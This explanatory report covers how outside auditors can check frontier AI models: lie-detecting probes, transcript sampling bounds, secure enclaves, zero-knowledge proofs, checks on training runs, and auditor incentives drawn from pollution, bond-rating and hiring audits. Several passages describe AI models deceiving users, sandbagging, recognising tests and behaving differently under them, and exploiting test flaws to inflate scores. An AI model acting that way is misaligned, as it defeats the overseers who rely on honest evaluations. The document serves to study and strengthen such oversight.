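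The size of these gains depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the substitute had the opposite answer but similar confidence. When the researchers instead chose the nearest input with the opposite answer, auditors could detect the substitution nearly perfectly from the score behind the answer alone.

The experiments on lies used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main experiment, the model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about a simple statement, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instruction.

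Giving the probe access to one hidden layer raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, the probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, it averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. At 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 on average across the four models.

Goyal and colleagues draw level curves to show when one resource can replace another. Each curve connects combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. Two of the results for Mistral lie almost on the same curve. With the largest probe, 3,000 transcripts and the word probabilities gave an average score of 0.883, while 180 transcripts and one hidden layer gave 0.884. An auditor who could not see the hidden layer could get about the same result by collecting nearly 17 times as many transcripts.

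The same trade fails on Qwen, where no amount of data tested made up for the lack of a hidden layer. Without hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts again gave a score of about 0.88, but 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. When a level curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, as it does over much of the range of computing power in the manipulation task, adding more of that resource doesn't improve the audit. A rule based on one model or one task could therefore require access that an auditor doesn't need or accept a substitute that doesn't work.

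The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the others. When a model chose a wrong answer to a dangerous question because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Adding training transcripts slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar kinds of lie for every probe with access to hidden layers. The researchers suggest that these probes may have learned to detect signs that a model was instructed to deceive, which may be absent from other kinds of lie.

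The results are evidence that the value of access depends on the task, but the exact numbers may not apply to a frontier developer. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features. The language models were open-weight, so the researchers could inspect them freely, and the transcripts came from a benchmark. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which a real auditor looking for a secret lie may not have. Better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources, so the curves are a lower bound on what is possible. The study also leaves out training data, internal documents and the option of choosing each question based on the previous answer.

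### What 3,000 clean transcripts can prove

Much of an auditor's work is reading samples, for instance to check whether an AI agent exceeded its permissions. If an auditor reads *n* transcripts drawn at random from the company's logs and finds no violations, the unread transcripts could still contain some. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how common they are.

Let *p* be the share of all transcripts that contain a violation. The chance that one random transcript is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

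(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

For 3,000 transcripts, that limit is 0.1%. If the company ran its agents a million times, the clean sample is consistent with as many as 1,000 violations, which might be trivial slips or serious violations concentrated in a single week. To lower the limit to ten in a million, the auditor would have to read 300,000 transcripts. The limit also assumes that the reader recognises every violation. A reader who notices only half of them needs twice as many transcripts for the same assurance.

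The formula doesn't work if the developer chooses the sample. If 5% of the million transcripts contain violations, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. But if the developer hands over 3,000 transcripts that its monitoring software has cleared, the auditor may well find none. The formula would still give 0.1%, even though the true rate is 5%. To prevent this, the auditor has to select the sample at random from a complete list that the developer fixed beforehand. Records of computing use could help show whether runs are missing from the list.

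An auditor who stages tests instead of reading logs faces a different problem, because the model may recognise the tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and follows the rules whenever it recognises one. It would then break the rules in only 0.1% of tests. There is a 5% chance that 3,000 tests would all be clean, in which case the auditor could report an upper bound of 0.1% for a model whose real rate is 1%. If the model recognised every test, the auditor could learn nothing about its behaviour in real tasks from any number of clean results.

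Models already often recognise that they are being tested in some evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, and Apollo found little sign of cheating. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. Some cases may also not appear in the written reasoning, since Transluce found that newer models no longer write down whom they think they are talking to.

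*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model adapts to being tested, even exhaustive testing in one setting may not distinguish a safe model from one that behaves differently elsewhere. For such models, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) does not treat an absence of observed failures as strong evidence of safety. It proposes that auditors train a classifier on the model's activations to see whether they reveal that a test is under way. If they do, the model has the information it would need to behave differently during tests, whether or not it has done so yet. This is a strong argument for white-box access, because the model's outputs may never show that it has this information.

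### What an audit report should state

Readers can't judge an auditor's finding of no problems without knowing how the auditor reached it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report this. An audit card states who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. For each item, the auditor should justify the choices made and state the assumptions and limitations.

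Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only 7 specified the evaluators' access and resources, and only 3 covered matters such as how the evaluators were selected or their conflicts of interest. None identified what change to the system would make the findings obsolete. Only 2 of 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies called for access and resources to be reported, so auditors had little outside pressure to disclose them.

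Filling in an audit card can't fix a poor audit. The scores measured disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Small auditors may also not have time to fill in the card, and someone would still need to check that the answers are true.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its own advice, which is more detailed about the test itself. Much of it concerns the harness, meaning the tools, memory and instructions a model is given. It says evaluators should state whether a test measures the most a model can do, compares models under equal conditions, or checks how well safeguards resist attack, because each calls for a different harness. In one set of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising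 at the highest budget, so the score was a lower limit on what the model could do.

Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. OpenAI wants reports to describe such checks, along with refusals, faulty tasks, leaked answers and signs that the model recognised the test.

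This is sensible advice, but the evaluators would be testing OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's list of what reports should include does not mention who selected or paid the evaluator, and all the details are subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". The advice also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where a model's awareness of the test matters most.

A report on the 3,000 clean transcripts would need information from both proposals, because readers can't tell from the number alone whether the 0.1% bound applies. An audit card would state the limits on data sampling, which here should include who picked the transcripts and whether the list was complete. If the transcripts came from staged tests, OpenAI's proposal would add the harness, the budget and the share of runs in which the model appeared to notice it was being tested.

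## Checking a model or a training run without seeing its secrets

Even a complete audit card can't show that the auditor tested the model customers use, or that the developer trained it as claimed. An auditor with a copy of the weights and the training data could check both, but developers have good reasons to refuse. The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and governments increasingly treat the theft of weights as a national security matter.

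The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret. If the developer sees them, they may end up in the training data, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that examined 31 models and found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of them. An auditor who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface sends the company every question in readable form.

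### A fingerprint for the weights

Most technical answers to this problem start with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can recover the weights from the hash or find a second file that matches it. A developer that publishes a model's hash therefore commits to those exact weights without revealing them.

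If the developer leaves the filters, hidden instructions and tools around the model out of the hash, it can change the product without changing the hash. Customers also can't calculate the hash themselves, because they receive only the model's text. Something they trust has to calculate it for them, both during the audit and in everyday service.

### Running the audit in protected hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory with a temporary key, which disappears when the enclave shuts down. Before anyone sends secrets to the enclave, the chip signs a report containing a hash of the software running inside, a process called hardware attestation. Anyone can check the signature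 against the manufacturer's certificates. If the software is public and always builds into an identical file, they can also rebuild it and compare its hash with the one in the report.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete audit around this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a report on both.
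3. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then sends its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, runs the test, and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the result to the hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
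6. When customers use the model, it runs in an enclave too. If the model's hash doesn't match the log, the enclave refuses to run it. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

The sixth step connects the audit to the product. It is also the most demanding step for the developer, which would have to serve its customers from enclaves. Without this step, the log proves only that a model with a certain hash once got a certain result.

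The prototype ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU) and limited memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the uncompressed model on a GPU produced 202, about 110 times as many. At the prices the researchers report, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU's cost is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

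The compression also weakens the conclusion, because an enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full model but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%.

Newer hardware should remove most of the slowdown. NVIDIA says its H100, a GPU with its own enclave, loses less than 5% of its speed. The pilots so far have cited this figure without testing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial on the H100 by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used no real secrets. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The exercise took 28 minutes,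 but the computers needed only 71 seconds because the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

The first trial with real secrets came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an H100 enclave. AVERI's questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the industry consortium MLCommons and covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

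Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge gaps in these guarantees. Their design lets a party hide parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google's code relied on too many of its own functions for this to work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore had to trust, among others, the company they were testing. The technical report gives no test scores, and nothing in the procedure confirms that the tested weights are those of the model Google's customers use.

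The pilot shows that a developer and an auditor can both keep real secrets during a test of a commercial model small enough to fit on one GPU. The largest models need many linked GPUs, and the team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model. The American standards institute NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

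Everyone involved must also trust the chip's manufacturer. An enclave protects its users as long as the manufacturer and the cloud provider don't collude and nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. Researchers have broken the protections of several enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can decide which result to believe. Repeating the audit makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the weights and the questions.

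### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In an audit, the statement might be "the model with this published hash gave this answer to this question". The developer runs the model and records the intermediate numbers, then uses cryptography to show that these hidden numbers satisfy the right equations. If the model divides *a* by *c*, the equation is *a* = *b* × *c* + *r*, where *b* is the result and *r* is a remainder smaller than *c*. For 17 divided by 5, this is 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. A language model's answer takes billions of such steps, but the auditor checks one compact proof that covers them all, and a developer that cheated on any step would have a negligible chance of passing.

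*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to both training and audits. In its system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to its training data and model weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose an audit, which is a calculation on the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof. For example, a photographer could ask whether any training image closely resembles one of theirs.

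The models were small. One was a film recommender, and the others were versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. A copyright check on 1,020 pictures of flowers cost $108. Testing whether the recommender had pushed a film down its rankings cost 42 cents for a rough answer and $10.59 for a more precise one. The most expensive audit tested how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs, which meant training it twice, at an estimated $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays for an average financial audit, but that fee covers the whole company.

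Researchers have since proved answers from much larger models:

| System | Largest model | Reported speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit (2024) | A few million parameters | 47.5 to 328 seconds per training image | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
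| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

The zkLLM timing comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The last two rows come from *Sable* (2026) by Solberg, who built the Sable system and describes Anthropic's FlashProve as concurrent work. FlashProve was tested at close to frontier scale on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. By default, each proof covers just one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply by a looser standard.

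Sable produces a proof for a whole reply. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so an auditor could get proofs for 3,000 transcripts of that length for about $190. However, each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. Sable is therefore suited to models whose weights are already public.

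Both systems prove that an answer came from a version of the model that the developer has converted to whole numbers. The conversion is necessary because a proof needs exact results, whereas GPUs normally do arithmetic with rounded decimals, and their results shift slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Sable's converted model differs from the original on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A proof about the converted model is therefore weak evidence about the product unless the developer serves that version to customers.

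Checks can take less computation if they provide less certainty or less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method in which a developer commits to all the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values and weights along selected paths through the network. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, sampling for services that answer a constant stream of questions, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

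### Checking how a model was trained

A developer might say that it removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data. Tests of the finished model may show that it has little knowledge of viruses, but they don't show what it was trained on. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed collecting evidence from the chips used for training. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, developers would keep records explaining how training had produced those snapshots, and inspectors would track who owned the chips.

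An inspector can test such records by repeating parts of the run. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out a version of this for scientific experiments:

1. The researcher divides the training run into short segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each.
2. After each pass through the data, the researcher combines the checkpoints' hashes into one and publishes it.
3. A random number that didn't exist before publication decides which segments the verifier will check, so the researcher can't prepare those segments specially.
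4. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The two won't match exactly, because of the same rounding that complicates zero-knowledge proofs, so the verifier has to allow a small difference. For a frontier model, the verifier would also need the weights and data for each segment, and would probably have to work in an enclave or on the developer's premises.

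Like samples of transcripts, spot checks are good at catching widespread cheating but can easily miss a rare case. If a developer taught the model something forbidden in just one of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore discusses tests that take little compute, which an inspector could apply to every segment.

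Liu and Sharma (2026) combine the two ideas in *Training Witnesses*. Their method takes quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training and occasionally has the trainer replay part of the run. It can also check whether particular data went into the run. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it added little work for the trainer. That is promising, but a frontier run spreads each step over thousands of chips, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

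Zero-knowledge proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but the longest time it reports, 130.6 seconds, is for a single 512-token sample. At that speed, one machine would need about 80,000 years to prove a full run that trained the same model on ten trillion tokens. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that researchers still need better ways to combine proofs of many training steps to get beyond toy examples.

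All these methods start from a run that the developer has declared, so they can't reveal a secret run or extra training after the last recorded checkpoint. To find either, an auditor would need to compare the declared runs with a complete record of the company's chip use. If the chips ran for 100 million hours in a year and the declared runs account for 95 million, the remaining five million hours would be enough to train a sizeable model. The records could also be false, so AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs and chip inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers a rule that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. A developer could then still train a model in secret, but would have trouble using it at scale.

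### What a proof of computation can't prove

A perfect proof shows that a certain program produced a certain output from certain inputs, but not that the program was a good test. In ZKAudit's copyright check, for example, software reduces each picture to a list of features and measures how similar the lists are. If the software doesn't recognise a cropped copy of a photograph, the developer can give the photographer a valid proof that the check found nothing similar, even though the copy is in the training data.

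Safety tests have the same weakness. An enclave can certify that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests even if the requests were so crude that any model would have refused them. And although the enclave hides the questions from the developer, the model still processes them and may detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect both construct validity (a test measures what it is supposed to measure) and ecological validity (its results hold in ordinary use). Cryptography can't protect either, and secret questions make the job harder, since outside experts can't criticise a test they haven't seen. An auditor could partly remedy this by publishing a hash of its questions before the test and the questions themselves once it no longer needs them. Anyone could then confirm that the model had faced those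 questions and debate whether they were any good.

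## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from pollution, bond-rating and hiring audits

In most third-party audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors have worked this way for decades, and their history shows that the arrangement can corrupt reports. A large experiment in India suggests that changing it makes auditors more honest.

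### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safeguards don't work. An honest report may cost the auditor the client's future business, along with any part of this year's fee that the client can hold back. A false report costs the auditor nothing unless someone exposes it. If only money matters, honesty pays when

*d* × *P* > *q* × *V* + *B*

Here *d* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *P* is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines and lost work. On the other side, *q* is the chance that an honest report loses the client, *V* is the profit the auditor expects from that client in later years, and *B* is any payment that depends on a good result, including a bribe.

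In an invented example, an auditor expects $500,000 of future profit from a client and has a 60% chance of losing it after an unfavourable report. The client can also hold back $50,000 of this year's fee. There is a 5% chance that someone exposes a false report, which would cost the auditor $2 million. The table shows how three reforms change these numbers. With random assignment, an outside body picks the auditor, and the client can't replace it. With pooled pay, a common fund pays a flat fee whatever the auditor reports. With re-checks, a second team repeats one audit in five and always detects a false report when it does.

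| Arrangement | Cost of an honest report | Expected penalty for a false one | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $350,000 | $100,000 | False report |
| Pooled pay only | $300,000 | $100,000 | False report |
| Random assignment only | $50,000 | $100,000 | Honest report |
| Re-checks only | $350,000 | $400,000 | Honest report |
| All three | $0 | $400,000 | Honest report |

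Paying auditors from a common pool does little on its own, because a client that still chooses its auditor can drop it. Random assignment and re-checks are each enough to deter a false report here, but only by a margin of $50,000. A slightly larger bribe would defeat random assignment, and an offer of $700,000 in future business would defeat the re-checks. With all three reforms in place, the client would have to offer more than $400,000 to buy a false report.

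The formula leaves out conscience and treats every false report as deliberate. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they want to. If they are right, better incentives might change very little.

### An experiment on polluters in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the three reforms together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

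The scheme's rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants in the control group reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

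The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
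- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, presumably because implausibly clean ones would have been more likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives changed auditors' behaviour, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

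The treated plants also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they could not say how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could undermine the effect of higher pay by bribing the auditor, and without random assignment, auditors could still win business with a reputation for leniency.

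Even during the experiment, between a quarter and a little over a third of the plants filed no audit report, depending on the year and the group. Auditors also still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls only for the visit, as Volkswagen's cars did for emissions tests.

### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor faces the same conflict of interest, but the remedy relied on an agreed way to measure pollution. The team that repeated the auditors' readings measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, and the law set the limits. If an auditor reported a reading well below the limit and the team found one far above it, there was reason to doubt the auditor's report.

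No equivalent instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Two competent, honest auditors may therefore reach different conclusions, and a dishonest one can pass off a false report as a difference of opinion. The chance of exposure, *d* in the formula, then falls towards zero. If it were 1%, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $35 million for honesty to be more profitable.

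A second team could still re-check narrower facts by repeating a stored test on the same weights, confirming which version the auditor examined, or reading a random sample of the same transcripts. A bonus for accuracy might work for these tasks, but for broader judgements it could reward auditors for guessing what the second team will think. Giving several evaluation groups access on equal terms, as the researchers who signed the September open letter suggested, according to Jefferson Public Radio, would allow a looser kind of re-check. Softening a finding would be riskier for an evaluator if a rival might publish it.

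Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Not every evaluator can examine both a model's internals and a company's security. If there were three qualified auditors and five developers, an auditor could expect to audit the same developer again soon, even under random assignment.

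The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator. Duflo and colleagues matched 8,627 of its inspections with 4,269 actions, which ranged from warning letters to orders to cut off a plant's electricity. An honest audit of an AI developer might not change the developer's behavior if nobody with comparable powers reads it.

### Bond ratings before 2008

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. This arrangement could fail badly, as it did with mortgage bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

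Agencies also made honest mistakes, since their methods assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate error from the conflict of interest. One compared how two teams at a single agency judged complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, a general lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the gap.

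The other study compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The formula predicts this, because a larger *V* means the agency has more to lose by being honest.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the bond-rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. An agency no longer had to please a bond's seller to be paid, but the seller still chose the agency.

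Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, fears that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating market. The incentives are similar. If anything, AI auditors can more easily excuse a wrong answer, because investors eventually learn whether a bond defaults, but the public may never see a model's dangerous ability.

### New York City's hiring audits

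New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The auditor uses an agreed calculation, which safety auditors lack, to compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer then posts a summary online.

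For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, less than 5%, and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that has ignored the law or interpreted it conveniently.

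An employer also has little to gain from posting a bad result, which a rejected applicant might use in a discrimination claim. The law sets no passing score, so a bad result doesn't by itself require the employer to stop using the tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. As in Gujarat, the problems with the original checks emerged only when someone repeated them.

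Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool would not have solved the main problem with New York's hiring-audit law, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it is not audited at all. A frontier developer could similarly avoid an audit of an internal model by claiming that the model is out of scope.

### What changed after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing it and $27 million for other work. When an auditor has side business like this with a client, even very good re-checks may not deter a false report. If the auditor in the worked example also expected $5 million of future consulting profit from the client, an honest report would cost it $3.35 million on average. That is more than the $2 million penalty, so the auditor would gain from a false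 report even if it were certain to be exposed.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the rules that followed it restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits, and required companies to disclose more about those services. The act also created an audit overseer, which Brundage and colleagues use as a model for their proposal. The overseer decides who can audit public companies, and investigates and fines auditors. In the formula, limits on other services reduce *V*, while an active overseer raises *d* and *P*.

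The act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. This weakens managers' influence over the auditor, but the company still chooses and pays. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, testified that companies should have to change their audit firm at regular intervals, but the act didn't require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

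AI auditing could adopt the limits on auditors' side business quickly, because a contract or law can ban consulting without anyone agreeing on how to measure a model. The overseer would be harder to copy, because an overseer of financial auditors can check their files against established accounting and auditing standards, while an AI overseer would have to write most of its standards first.

### Who pays AI auditors in 2026

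In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted money from AI companies. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

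An auditor that refuses developers' money can still have its independence questioned. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. She has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

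Developers also give evaluators free model credits, which METR describes as significant. AVERI, Miles Brundage's non-profit, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators need to run the models they test, and credits can't make them rich. But a large test can use a lot of computing, so an evaluator that budgets for free credits would have trouble paying for its tests if a developer withdrew them after a bad report.

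Some non-profits do charge developers. FAR.AI, which studies AI safety, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it bills them to avoid subsidising private companies, and that it has strict safeguards for its independence. Its concern about subsidies is a reasonable objection to the donation model, in which charities pay for safety work on behalf of some of the world's most valuable companies. But charging developers means that the auditor is again paid by the company it audits.

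Commercial firms have entered the market too. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do professional work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. That September, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from within. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic's announcement also said the money should eventually come from another source.

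Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint group to sell services built on Anthropic's models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. AI researchers wrote in their September letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they examine. Accenture may do careful work, but an accounting firm with a comparable partnership would have trouble qualifying to audit its partner.

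Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a related problem, in which a firm helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits them. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Her example is still good, because such an auditor would be reporting on its own mistakes.

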